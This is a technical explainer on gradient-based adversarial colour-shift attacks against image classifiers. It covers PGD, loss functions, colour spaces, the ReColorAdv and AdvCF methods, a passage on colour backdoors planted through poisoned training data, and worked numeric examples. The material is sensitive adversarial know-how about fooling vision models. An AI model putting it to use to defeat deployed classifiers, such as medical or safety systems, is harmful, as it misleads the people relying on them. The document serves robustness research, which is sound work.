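# Gradient-based adversarial colour-shift attacks on image classifiers and why they need white-box access

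## Background: classifiers, colour and what an attacker can see

An adversarial colour shift is a change to an image's colours that an attacker chooses so that an image classifier mislabels the image while people still recognise the object. For example, an attacker might make a photograph of a bird slightly warmer or greener, so that the classifier labels it "frog" although people still see a bird. Several attacks use calculus to compute how the classifier's error would respond to a small change of colour, then shift the colours in the direction that increases the error. This computation uses the classifier's weights, the internal numbers set during training, so researchers usually class these gradient-based attacks as white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. Whether an attacker needs that knowledge to find a damaging colour shift depends on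 what else the attacker can see.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers, which programmers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network passes this list through layers of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions and ends with one number per class. These final numbers are the logits. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Z(x) stands for the logits of an image x. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities F(x) that add up to 1:

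F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and a picture of a cat produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives about 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for truck, so the label is "cat". Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so an attacker who wants a different label has to make another logit larger than the one for cat.

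### The loss and its two gradients

A loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The most common one, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. For the cat above it is 0.17, and it would rise to 1.05 if the probability of "cat" fell to 35%. The loss depends on the weights w, the image x and the correct label y, so we write it as L(w, x, y).

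During training, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which has one entry per weight, and adjusts each weight to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead, so they use the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. If the entry for a pixel's red value is positive, slightly more red raises the loss; if it is negative, slightly less red does. The loss is most sensitive to the colour values whose entries have the largest magnitudes. The gradient describes only small changes around the current image, so an attacker who wants to make a large change has to keep recomputing it.

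Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one expression:

min over w of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches an allowed set S for the change δ that raises the loss the most. The outer minimization trains a model to withstand that attack. Much of the difference between attacks is in the choice of S.

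### Adversarial examples and the usual limits on them

An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits two groups, one led by Szegedy and the other by Biggio, with independently finding in 2013 that gradient optimisation produces such inputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "truck" for the cat, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Untargeted attacks are easier because every successful targeted attack also meets the untargeted goal.

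Most of the literature measures how close the altered image is to the original using one of two distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A typical L-infinity limit is 8/255, or about 0.03, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

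Both distances poorly reflect how noticeable a colour shift is. Raising the red value of every pixel in a 32 by 32 image by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, and an L2 distance of 3.2. An attack that changed every value of every pixel by the full 8/255 would have an L2 distance of only 1.7. The tint is the larger change by both measures, but it leaves every outline in place, while the other attack can cover the picture with noise. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) starts from the premise that a uniform change of colour is harder to notice than separate changes to each pixel, so it can be larger. Carlini and Wagner had already conceded that no distance of this kind perfectly measures what people perceive.

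### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search within such limits is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity limit ε it goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
2. Move every colour value by a small fixed step α, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative.
3. Bring any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all values between 0 and 1.

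The attacker repeats these steps, often dozens of times or more. The procedure is called "descent", although the loss rises, because it is gradient descent on the negative of the loss. An older method takes a single step of the full size ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and pointed out that backpropagation, which supplies gradients during training, also computes the input gradient efficiently. The single step made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

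Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the allowed range on each of five images from two standard datasets. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions, which gave them a reason to treat PGD as the benchmark for all such attacks. Their evidence concerns changes to individual pixels, where the attacker can adjust thousands of numbers. A colour shift may have only a few numbers to adjust, and the search may not work as well in that case.

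### Four ways to write down a colour

Classifiers normally take RGB values as input, but an attacker can compute a shift in another colour space and convert the result back to RGB. The choice of colour space affects what the attack can change and how visible the change is.

RGB describes a pixel by its amounts of red, green and blue. Raising any of the three numbers also makes the pixel brighter, so RGB does not separate colour from brightness. Distances between RGB values correspond only weakly to the differences people see.

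HSV rearranges the same information into hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (the largest of the three RGB numbers). It separates colour from brightness only crudely, since pure yellow and pure blue have the same value but yellow looks far brighter. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, chose HSV because they considered it closer than RGB to human colour perception. Laidlaw and Feizi reject it as perceptually inaccurate. They also object that the conversion from RGB has abrupt jumps in its derivative, which matters for gradient methods.

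CIELAB has one coordinate for lightness and two for colour, one running from green to red and the other from blue to yellow. CIELUV also has one lightness and two colour coordinates, but it computes the colour pair by a different formula and is common in work with coloured lights. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced both in 1976 because equal distances in its earlier spaces did not match equal perceived differences, according to CIE's *Colorimetry* (2007). A limit on distance in either space comes much nearer to a limit on visible change. The match is still imperfect, as the CIE vocabulary describes CIELAB as only "approximately uniform", and Electropedia, the international electrotechnical dictionary, uses the same phrase for CIELUV.

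### Why colour is a plausible weak point

People name objects mainly by shape, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias, so they still recognise a blue banana as a banana. Hosseini and Poovendran, whose attack tries random shifts of hue and saturation, argue from this bias that a good classifier should also ignore changes of colour. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this. It reinforces any regularity that lowers the loss on the training images, so if most of the frogs in them are green, the classifier can lower its loss by using green as evidence of a frog.

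Image classifiers vary in how much they depend on colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of visual information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They showed 800 images from 16 everyday categories to twenty people, for a fifth of a second each, and ran the same images through a dozen networks. In greyscale, people kept 99.9% of their original accuracy. ResNet-50, a widely used network, kept 92.4% in a version with basic training, and the small network MobileNetV3 kept 85.9%. Some models came much closer to people. A version of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, kept 98.4%.

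So colour contributes to the networks' decisions, but it is a secondary cue in everyday photographs. Cutting the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys local shape, left the same ResNet-50 with 27.6% of its accuracy. Smoothing away texture left it with 79.5%, which is evidence against the older, often repeated claim that such networks rely mainly on texture. Unlike with everyday photographs, greyscale conversion cut accuracy substantially on most of the medical datasets that Burgert and colleagues tried, as one would expect where the colour of a stained cell or a patch of skin carries diagnostic information.

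These figures probably understate how much an attacker could achieve by changing colour. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 photographs with high confidence, so they were easy cases. More importantly, greyscale conversion is the same operation for every picture, whereas an attacker looks for the tint that most disrupts the classification of a given picture. A network that copes well without colour can still fail when the colours are misleading.

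### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to find that tint depends on what the attacker can see of the target model, the one under attack. Three levels of access matter for colour attacks.

| Access | What the attacker has | What it offers the search |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and weights | The exact input gradient, for any image |
| Black-box, score-based | A probability or logit per class for each submitted image | The loss at that image, but no direct view of its slope |
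| Black-box, label-only | The top label for each submitted image | Whether the label has changed, and nothing about how close it came |

An attacker who receives probabilities, as in the middle row, can calculate the loss of every image submitted, because cross-entropy is a function of the probability of the correct class. The probabilities don't show how to change the image next, but the attacker can estimate this by submitting slightly different images and comparing the results. If the attacker sees only labels, most small changes to the image have no visible effect on the output.

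Definitions of white-box access vary a little. NIST includes knowledge of the training data, while *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) requires complete knowledge of the target model. The architecture and weights are enough to compute a gradient. NIST calls intermediate cases grey-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker who cannot see the target's weights may also craft the image on a similar model they own and hope that it fools the target too, which researchers call transfer.

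### Attacking a normal model and planting a backdoor

All of this assumes a model whose training nobody has tampered with. The attacker takes the trained classifier and fits a colour shift to one image. A different image will generally need a different shift.

A backdoor attack starts earlier, with the training data. In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues add the same three numbers to every pixel's colour values in a small share of the training images, 5% in their main experiments, and label those images with a class the attacker chooses. A classifier trained on this data works normally on ordinary images but assigns the chosen class to images with that tint. The attacker can then apply the same shift to any image. Jiang and colleagues distinguish their method from earlier colour attacks on normal models, which they describe as gradient-based. Their own search for a good tint uses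 no gradients, and they assume no knowledge of the victim's model.

The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse because the altered pictures can look alike. The number of images a pattern works on doesn't always distinguish them either, since researchers have found single patterns of pixel changes that fool an untampered network on most pictures. A more reliable difference is what the attacker must control. A backdoor attacker has to alter both the training data and the images the finished model receives, while someone attacking a normal model alters only those images but has to find a weakness that training left by accident.

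## The typical formulation: adjusting a few colour parameters by gradient descent

To search for such a weakness with gradients, an attacker writes the recolouring as a function with adjustable numbers. The function is a colour map: it assigns an output colour to every input colour, and the attacker applies it to all the pixels of the image. The adjustable numbers are the colour parameters, θ. An original image x then becomes

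x′ = T_θ(x)

and the attacker looks for the colour parameters that

minimise adversarial loss(F(x′), y) + λ · penalty(θ), with θ in an allowed range

Here F is the target model and y is the correct label. The adversarial loss is low when the model mislabels the image, the penalty is low when the recolouring is mild, and λ sets the penalty's weight. PGD on pixels solves a similar problem but adjusts every colour value of every pixel directly.

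### The colour map, the range and the penalty

The simplest colour map adds the same three numbers, t = (t_R, t_G, t_B), to the red, green and blue of every pixel. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) uses maps with one parameter each. Its brightness attack adds one number to all three channels, its contrast attack multiplies them by one factor, and two further attacks shift the hue or scale the saturation. *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) changes only the lightness, by adjusting a curve that maps old lightness values to new ones and has 64 straight segments with one parameter each. ReColorAdv and AdvCF use more flexible colour maps. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the general method, which is to feed the output of a parametric transformation into the target network and backpropagate through both.

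An attacker can constrain the colour map with hard limits, a penalty or both. Hsiung and colleagues use hard limits. Brightness may change by at most 0.2 in either direction, the factors for contrast and saturation must stay between 0.7 and 1.3, and hue may move anywhere on the colour wheel. A penalty discourages large changes without forbidding them. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes an attack called Adversarial Colour Enhancement, in which the penalty grows as each parameter of a colour curve moves away from its starting value. At their starting values, the parameters leave the image unchanged.

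The weight λ is hard to choose. Carlini and Wagner tested the trade-off on handwritten digits, using a constant c that multiplies the adversarial loss instead of the penalty, so a small c corresponds to a large λ. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the images more than necessary. They therefore search for the smallest c that works on each image, which requires running the whole attack many times. Laidlaw and Feizi fix λ at 0.05 for every image, which takes much less computation but will penalize changes too heavily for some images and too lightly for others.

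### Cross-entropy or margin

The adversarial loss has to turn "the model is wrong" into a number with a useful slope. According to *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, most attacks now use cross-entropy, a difference of logits, or a ratio of such differences. An attacker who minimises takes the negative of cross-entropy. The difference of logits gives the margin loss:

margin loss = max( Z(x′)_y − highest other logit, −κ )

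For the cat with logits 4, 2 and 1, the margin is 4 − 2 = 2, and the label changes when the margin drops below zero. The constant κ ≥ 0 sets how far below zero the attacker wants to push the margin. With κ = 0, the loss is constant once the label changes, so only the penalty still has a gradient, and gradient descent moves the colours back towards the original.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) shows that the margin loss is the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one that pushes the image away from the correct class and one that pulls it towards the strongest rival. In the cat example, the cross-entropy is 0.17 for "cat" and 2.17 for "dog". The difference equals the margin, 2, because softmax divides every class by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction.

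Because of this cancellation, the slope of the margin with respect to the two logits is always 1 and −1, however confident the model is. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. That is 0.16 for the cat, but it would be about two billionths if the correct logit led its only serious rival by 20.

Whether the shrinkage does harm depends on the rest of the attack. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions, each combined with a penalty on the size of the change, and cross-entropy performed worst. It fooled the digit classifier every time, but in a typical test it needed an average L2 change of 4.35, against 3.47 for the margin loss. They traced the problem to the gradient, which grew from about a millionth near the original image to about a half near the adversarial one, so no single weight could balance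 the loss against the penalty throughout the attack. Yet in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020), which introduced AdvCF, Zhao, Liu and Larson found that the two losses gave similar results. The findings probably differ because AdvCF's basic attack has no penalty and divides each gradient by its length before taking a step, so a small gradient moves the colours as far as a large one.

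Rescaling a gradient has no effect once the computer has rounded it to zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify rounding and underflow as reasons why attacks with cross-entropy make models look more robust than they are. The smallest positive number in the common 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a slope of 2 × 10⁻⁹ is rounded to zero. To avoid this, they divide the logits by the gap between the two highest, up to a constant factor, before computing cross-entropy, which keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

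### The loop

With a colour map and a loss in hand, the attacker runs a short loop:

1. Recolour the original image with the current θ.
2. Run the target model on the result and compute the adversarial loss and the penalty.
3. Differentiate the total with respect to θ, by backpropagating through the network to the pixels and then through the colour map to the parameters.
4. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
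5. Clip θ to the allowed range.
6. Stop if the label has changed or the steps have run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

Step 1 always starts from the original image, not the last recoloured one, so changes cannot accumulate and the limit on θ applies to the total change.

Attacks differ in how they compute each step from the gradient. Hsiung and colleagues use only the gradient's sign, as PGD does when it changes pixels under an L-infinity limit. Laidlaw and Feizi use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Carlini and Wagner got results of the same quality from Adam and plain gradient descent, but Adam reached them much faster.

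The stopping rule and the starting point also vary. Laidlaw and Feizi run all the steps (300 in their main tests) and keep the version with the lowest loss. Hsiung and colleagues stop at the first wrong label. Without this rule, their attack success rate fell by about two percentage points, presumably because later steps returned some images to the correct label. Zhao and colleagues begin with the unchanged image, while Hsiung and colleagues begin with random parameters and, in one experiment, try five starts. Restarts are sensible because a search over hue alone can only go forwards or backwards and may get stuck.

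### The gradient of a uniform shift

For a uniform shift, step 3 has a simple answer. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the colour of pixel i, a list of three numbers for red, green and blue. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute these exactly. The recoloured pixel is x′ᵢ = xᵢ + t, so raising t_R by a tiny amount raises the red value of every pixel by the same amount. By the chain rule, the effects add up:

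gradient with respect to t = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N

The gradient for the shift in each channel is the sum of the per-pixel gradients in that channel. Other colour maps give weighted sums. For the contrast factor, which multiplies every colour value, the weight is the colour value, so bright pixels count for more than dark ones. For a curve, each pixel contributes only to the gradients of the parameters that affect its colour value.

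The gradient for a uniform shift is a sum over all the pixels, so their contributions can cancel. If half the pixels would help the attacker by becoming redder and the other half by becoming less red, the contributions cancel and the shift achieves nothing. An attack that changes pixels separately avoids this by moving each one in its own best direction. For a small limit ε, it lowers the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the gradient entries. A uniform shift must add the entries before taking the absolute value, so to this approximation it can never do better at the same limit.

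A uniform colour shift can be far less effective than changing each pixel separately. If the gradients at the 89,401 pixels of a 299 by 299 image were equally large but had random signs, their effects would nearly cancel, and a uniform shift would be several hundred times weaker than separate changes of the same size. A uniform shift therefore works only if the gradients of many pixels have the same sign, which happens when the model's output depends on the picture's overall tint.

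In exchange, the attacker can make a larger change, because adding t to two pixels leaves the difference between them unchanged. Edges and shading survive until some values reach 0 or 1. Under a per-pixel limit of 8/255, by contrast, two neighbouring pixels of the same colour can end up 16/255 apart, and a smooth patch of sky becomes speckled. Laidlaw and Feizi set their limit for RGB at 0.1 per channel and still found the results almost indistinguishable from the originals. Their colour map is more flexible than a uniform shift, but it also changes all pixels of the same colour in the same way.

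Clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 also affects the gradient. Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping an image inside the loss creates flat spots, where a value has passed the limit and its derivative is zero. An attack that changes each pixel separately can get stuck at individual pixels for this reason. In a uniform shift, the clipped pixels of an overexposed white cloud add nothing to the gradient for t, but the rest of the image still contributes.

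### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image of two pixels, (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), and a model that chooses between "apple" and "pear". The correct label is "apple". The model looks only at the mean colour, and its margin, the logit for "apple" minus the logit for "pear", is

margin = w · (mean colour) + b, with w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −0.7

The mean colour is (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), so the margin is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.1. Since the margin is positive, the model correctly classifies the image as "apple".

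Each pixel makes up half of the mean, so the gradient of the margin with respect to either pixel is half of w, or (1, −0.5, 0.5). The two add up to (2, −1, 1), the gradient with respect to t. More red raises the margin, more green lowers it, and more blue raises it. The attacker wants a lower margin and so moves each channel against the sign of its entry. If the limit is 0.05 per channel, a full signed step gives

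t = (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05)

The pixels become (0.55, 0.35, 0.15) and (0.35, 0.55, 0.15), and their mean is (0.45, 0.45, 0.15). The new margin is 0.9 − 0.45 + 0.15 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the model classifies the image as "pear". Any step above 0.025 per channel would have been enough to change the label. This model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and one step finds the best shift, while an attack on a real network usually takes several steps.

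More restricted colour maps can also fool this model, but less efficiently. A brightness change adds the same number to all three channels, so its gradient is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. Green partly cancels the effect of the other two channels, so the attacker has to darken the image by more than 0.05, twice the change needed when the three numbers could be chosen freely. A contrast factor c changes the margin to 0.8c − 0.7, which is negative when c is below 0.875. Both changes are well within the ranges that Hsiung and colleagues allow.

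An attack that changed the two pixels separately, with the same limit of 0.05, would also end at −0.1. The pixels' gradients point in the same direction, so applying the same shift to both doesn't weaken the attack. If the margin instead depended on the colour difference between the two pixels, their gradients would be equal and opposite and would sum to zero, so no uniform shift could change the label. Separate changes still could, and so could a more flexible colour map, because the two pixels have different colours and the map can shift them differently.

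### Why the colour conversion must be differentiable

An attacker working in a colour space other than RGB converts the image, changes its colours, and converts it back. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the stages between θ and the loss. If one of these stages has no derivative, or has one that jumps, the gradient for θ is missing or misleading.

The conversion to HSV is built from maxima, minima and case distinctions. In the version that Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *HVI*, give, Δ is the largest of the three RGB values minus the smallest, and the saturation is Δ divided by the largest. The hue, on a scale from 0 to 6, depends on which channel is largest:

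- red: (G − B)/Δ, plus 6 if the result is negative
- green: 2 + (B − R)/Δ
- blue: 4 + (R − G)/Δ

Pure red sits at both ends of this scale. The colours (0.8, 0.21, 0.20) and (0.8, 0.20, 0.21) are nearly identical reds, but their hues on the usual 360-degree wheel are 1° and 359°. Averaging the two numbers gives 180°, which is cyan. Adding a constant to the hue is safe if the program wraps the result round the wheel, as Hosseini and Poovendran do. Problems arise when an attack interpolates between hues or penalises the numerical distance between them.

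Greys cause a different difficulty because the formula for hue divides by Δ, which is close to zero for a grey pixel. If red is the largest value and blue the smallest, a tiny increase in green changes the hue by 1/Δ times that increase. This factor is about 1.7 for a vivid red with Δ = 0.6, and 100 for a near-grey with Δ = 0.01. *A spatial hue similarity measure for assessment of colourisation* (2020) notes, however, that viewers do not notice even large changes of hue where the colour is this weak.

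An attack that only recolours a fixed photograph has to differentiate the conversion from HSV back to RGB, but not the conversion to HSV, because the original's HSV values do not depend on θ and can be computed once. The conversion back is continuous but has corners where its derivative jumps. For example, as the hue moves from red to yellow, only the green value rises, and past yellow, green stays constant while red falls. Between corners, the derivative always exists. *UIEC^2-Net* (2021), a network for enhancing underwater photographs, relies on this property to learn by backpropagating through piecewise-linear curves.

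Hue is therefore hard to optimise, but gradient methods can still do it. Hsiung and colleagues took ten signed steps on the hue alone and cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, from 95.2% to 81.8%. Laidlaw and Feizi needed derivatives for a much more flexible map, so they replaced HSV with an approximation, HSV′, which arranges the colours in a hexagonal pyramid instead of the usual cone. In HSV′, 100 steps left an undefended CIFAR-10 model with 2.1% accuracy, compared with 4.4% in CIELUV and 8.2% in RGB. This doesn't show that HSV′ is the best choice, because the same numerical limit allows more visible changes in some colour spaces than in others.

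Another repair, used by Yan and colleagues to brighten dark photographs, is to replace the hue with its sine and cosine, which places the reds at 1° and 359° very close together. They also multiply both numbers by the saturation, which brings all the greys to the centre of the wheel. *DCCF* (2022), which concerns blending pasted objects into photographs, instead approximates a change of hue by rotating the RGB cube around its grey diagonal. A rotation is a matrix multiplication, so its derivative with respect to the colour is the same for every colour.

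Saving the image in an ordinary file rounds its colour values to whole numbers from 0 to 255. Attackers can't usefully differentiate this step because the slope of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner round only after the search, which slightly weakens their very small changes. Rounding should matter much less for a colour shift of 0.05, which is nearly 13 of the 255 steps.

### How many numbers the attacker adjusts

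The phrase "a few colour parameters" covers a wide range:

| Colour map | Parameters | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hue, saturation, brightness or contrast alone | 1 | One shift or factor for the whole image |
| Uniform RGB shift | 3 | One number per channel |
| Lightness curve (ALA) | 64 | One per straight piece |
| Colour curves (AdvCF) | 24 or 192 | 8 or 64 pieces for each of 3 channels |
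| Colour grid in RGB (ReColorAdv) | 46,875 | 25 × 25 × 25 grid points, 3 numbers each |
| Colour grid in CIELUV (ReColorAdv) | 49,152 | 16 × 32 × 32 grid points, 3 numbers each |
| No colour map: every value of a 299 × 299 image | 268,203 | 299 × 299 pixels, 3 numbers each |

The usefulness of the gradient depends largely on the number of parameters. Trying ten values of each parameter in every combination takes 1,000 runs of the model for a uniform shift, which has three parameters. That is feasible, but 24 parameters would take 10^24 runs. Hsiung and colleagues likewise note that the computation needed for a grid search over their own attacks grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all the parameters in one pass, whether there are three or 49,152.

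An attack that adjusts only one parameter can change an image in few ways. In the CIFAR-10 test where changing hue lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 13 points, changing brightness lowered it by 3 points, contrast by 1.5 and saturation by 1.2. Part of the gap must come from the limits on each parameter, since the attack could shift hue all the way round the colour wheel but could not change the others much. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, changing hue alone lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 50.9%, and changing hue and saturation together lowered it to 45.8%.

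Extra parameters also make the search harder. Hsiung and colleagues combined their four colour changes with a small rotation and compared two ways of tuning them. Adjusting all five parameters at once fooled the CIFAR-10 model on 31% of the images it had classified correctly, while adjusting them one after another fooled it on roughly 54%. They suspect the joint search does worse because it has more variables. Laidlaw and Feizi also found their attacks were stronger with 300 steps than with 100.

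The number of parameters in a colour map is a poor guide to how much it constrains the pixels' changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and 3,072 colour values, far fewer than the 49,152 parameters of ReColorAdv's CIELUV grid, but most of those parameters don't affect a given image. Each pixel takes its new colour from the eight grid points around its old one, so 1,024 pixels can involve at most 8,192 of the 16,384 points, and usually far fewer because many pixels have similar colours. If the colours in an image are varied enough, however, the grid can move many pixels almost independently. The limits and the smoothness penalty then have to supply the constraint that a uniform shift has by construction.

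## One colour rule for the whole image: ReColorAdv and AdvCF

ReColorAdv (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) and AdvCF (2020) each apply one colour map to the whole image, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. ReColorAdv uses a very flexible map and constrains it by tightly limiting every parameter. AdvCF relies instead on a less flexible map, and its parameter limits are loose enough that some colour values can move by more than half their range.

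### ReColorAdv's grid of colours

Laidlaw and Feizi treat each colour as a point in a cube, with its three coordinates scaled from 0 to 1. They fill the cube with a regular grid of points, and the attack chooses an output colour for each one. These output colours are the colour parameters. If the attack chooses a slightly bluish grey for the mid-grey grid point, every mid-grey pixel in the image turns that colour.

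Most pixels' colours fall between grid points. For each of these pixels, the attack averages the outputs of the eight grid points at the corners of the small cube around its colour, with more weight on the nearer corners. In this method, called trilinear interpolation, each corner's weight is the product of three fractions, one per axis. Suppose a colour lies a quarter of the way along the cube's red edge and halfway along its green and blue edges. The four corners on the nearer red side each have a weight of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1875, and the four on the far side each have a weight of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625. The eight weights add up to 1.

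Backpropagation uses the same weights. Let gᵢ again be the gradient for the colour of pixel i, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight of grid point j in that pixel's new colour. Then

gradient for the output at grid point j = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ gᵢ

The gradient for a uniform shift sums the gradients of every pixel, while the gradient for a grid point sums only those of pixels whose colours lie close to it. If the attacker would gain from darker reds and lighter blues, those gradients therefore no longer cancel. Gradients can still cancel among pixels of similar colour.

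### Keeping the grid under control

The RGB version has 25 grid points along each axis. An output may differ from its grid point by at most 0.1 per coordinate, or about 25 of the 255 steps in an image file. Interpolation averages the shifts at the corners, so no pixel can move further than the grid points do. The CIELUV version has 16 points along the lightness axis, L, and 32 along each of the two colour axes, U and V. Its limit is 0.06 per coordinate.

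Laidlaw and Feizi made the lightness axis coarser because, with a finer one, the attack sometimes recoloured light and dark versions of the same hue very differently. For instance, it might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

"Functional Adversarial Attacks" describes ReColorAdv's CIELUV limit in a way that doesn't match its own scaling. It describes 0.06 as 6 units of lightness and 3 units of U or V, and explains that people notice changes of colour more than changes of lightness. But the scaling divides U and V by 200, so 0.06 corresponds to 12 units of U or V, four times as many as described.

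The limits alone would still permit ugly results. Neighbouring grid points in the RGB version are 1/24, or about 0.042, apart, and each may move by 0.1. A red value of 0.50 could rise to 0.60 while a value of 0.54 fell to 0.44, which would reverse the shading on a red ball. A smoothness penalty discourages this. If s(g) is the shift at grid point g, meaning its output minus its original colour, then

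penalty = Σ over grid points g, Σ over neighbours h of g, ‖s(g) − s(h)‖

and the attack minimises the margin loss plus 0.05 times this penalty. A uniform shift costs nothing, because all the neighbouring shifts are equal, so the attack can tint the whole picture right up to the limit without any penalty. The sum also covers grid points whose colours do not occur in the image. Those points have no effect on the classifier, so only the penalty moves them, and it pulls them along with their neighbours.

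Because the formula does not square the lengths, one abrupt jump between two colours adds as much to the penalty as a series of small steps in the same direction with the same total length. The penalty therefore reduces the total variation without discouraging sharp boundaries in particular. Laidlaw and Feizi first formulated smoothness as a hard limit but found it difficult to enforce during the search. They also considered limiting how far apart the map may send two similar colours, but rejected that rule because a map that turns every colour into the same grey would satisfy it.

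### The search

The search uses the loop from the previous section. Adam computes the steps, and the attack clips every shift to its limit. At the learning rate of 0.001, Adam moves a parameter by roughly 0.001 per step, so the parameter needs about 100 steps to get from its starting value to the RGB limit. This is probably part of why 300 steps work better than 100.

The margin loss printed in the ReColorAdv paper has its terms in the wrong order for an untargeted attack. It subtracts the correct class's logit from the highest other logit, so minimising it would strengthen the correct label. Carlini and Wagner use this order for targeted attacks, where the subtracted logit belongs to the label the attacker wants. An implementation of the untargeted attack needs the reverse order, which Zhao and colleagues use for AdvCF.

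### What ReColorAdv achieves on undefended models

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked a ResNet-32, a small residual network, that classified 92.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. ReColorAdv cut its accuracy to 5.9% in RGB and 3.0% in CIELUV. Assuming the images the network already misclassified stayed misclassified, the attack fooled it on about 94% and 97% of the others. PGD, which changed each pixel separately within the usual limit of 8/255, cut accuracy to zero. Recolouring all pixels by one map therefore left accuracy only a few percentage points higher than PGD did on these small images.

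They conclude that CIELUV makes the attack both stronger and less visible, and they show an RGB example with bright green blotches. However, the comparison of strength depends on the CIELUV and RGB limits, which may not be equally strict. In *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ran ReColorAdv with a limit of 16/255 (about 0.063), close to the original CIELUV setting, and the largest change to any RGB value was 64 on the 255-step scale. The RGB version limits changes to about 25 steps, so some of CIELUV's advantage could come from allowing larger changes.

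Laidlaw and Feizi tested variations of the design in shorter runs of 100 steps. In one, they replaced the grid with a separate function for each channel, so that a pixel's new red value depended only on its old red value. At the same resolution, this cuts the number of parameters from 46,875 to 75. In RGB, the network's accuracy under attack was only slightly higher with the separate functions, at 9.3% against 8.2% for the full grid. The difference was larger in CIELUV, at 8.4% against 4.4%. They also matched the RGB limits on colour change to the eye's sensitivity, halving the limit to 0.05 for green, where changes are most noticeable, keeping it at 0.1 for red and raising it to 0.15 for blue. Accuracy barely changed, at 8.4%.

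The attack is less effective on larger photographs. Zhao, Liu and Larson tested it against Inception-V3, a 2016 network, on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. It fooled the network on 79.3% of the images at the limit of 16/255, and on 89.2% when they raised the limit to 51/255 and used a higher learning rate. One likely reason is that a 299 by 299 photograph has about 87 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so far more pixels share each grid point. When pixels of the same colour have opposite gradients, those gradients cancel. The networks and the number of classes also differ, so the comparison can't isolate this effect.

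### Combining a colour map with changes to single pixels

An attacker can recolour an image with one map and then change individual pixels slightly. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that this combination reaches images that neither method reaches alone. Their theorem concerns a greyscale image with at least two pixels and values x₁, …, xₙ between 0 and 1. The attacker may

- change each pixel separately by up to ε₁,
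- multiply every pixel by one factor c between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁, or
- multiply first and then change each pixel.

The theorem holds for any image that has at least one pixel brighter than ε₁/ε₂. The combination can produce every image that either method can produce alone, because the attacker can set c to 1 or skip the changes to individual pixels. The proof therefore needs only one image that neither method can produce alone.

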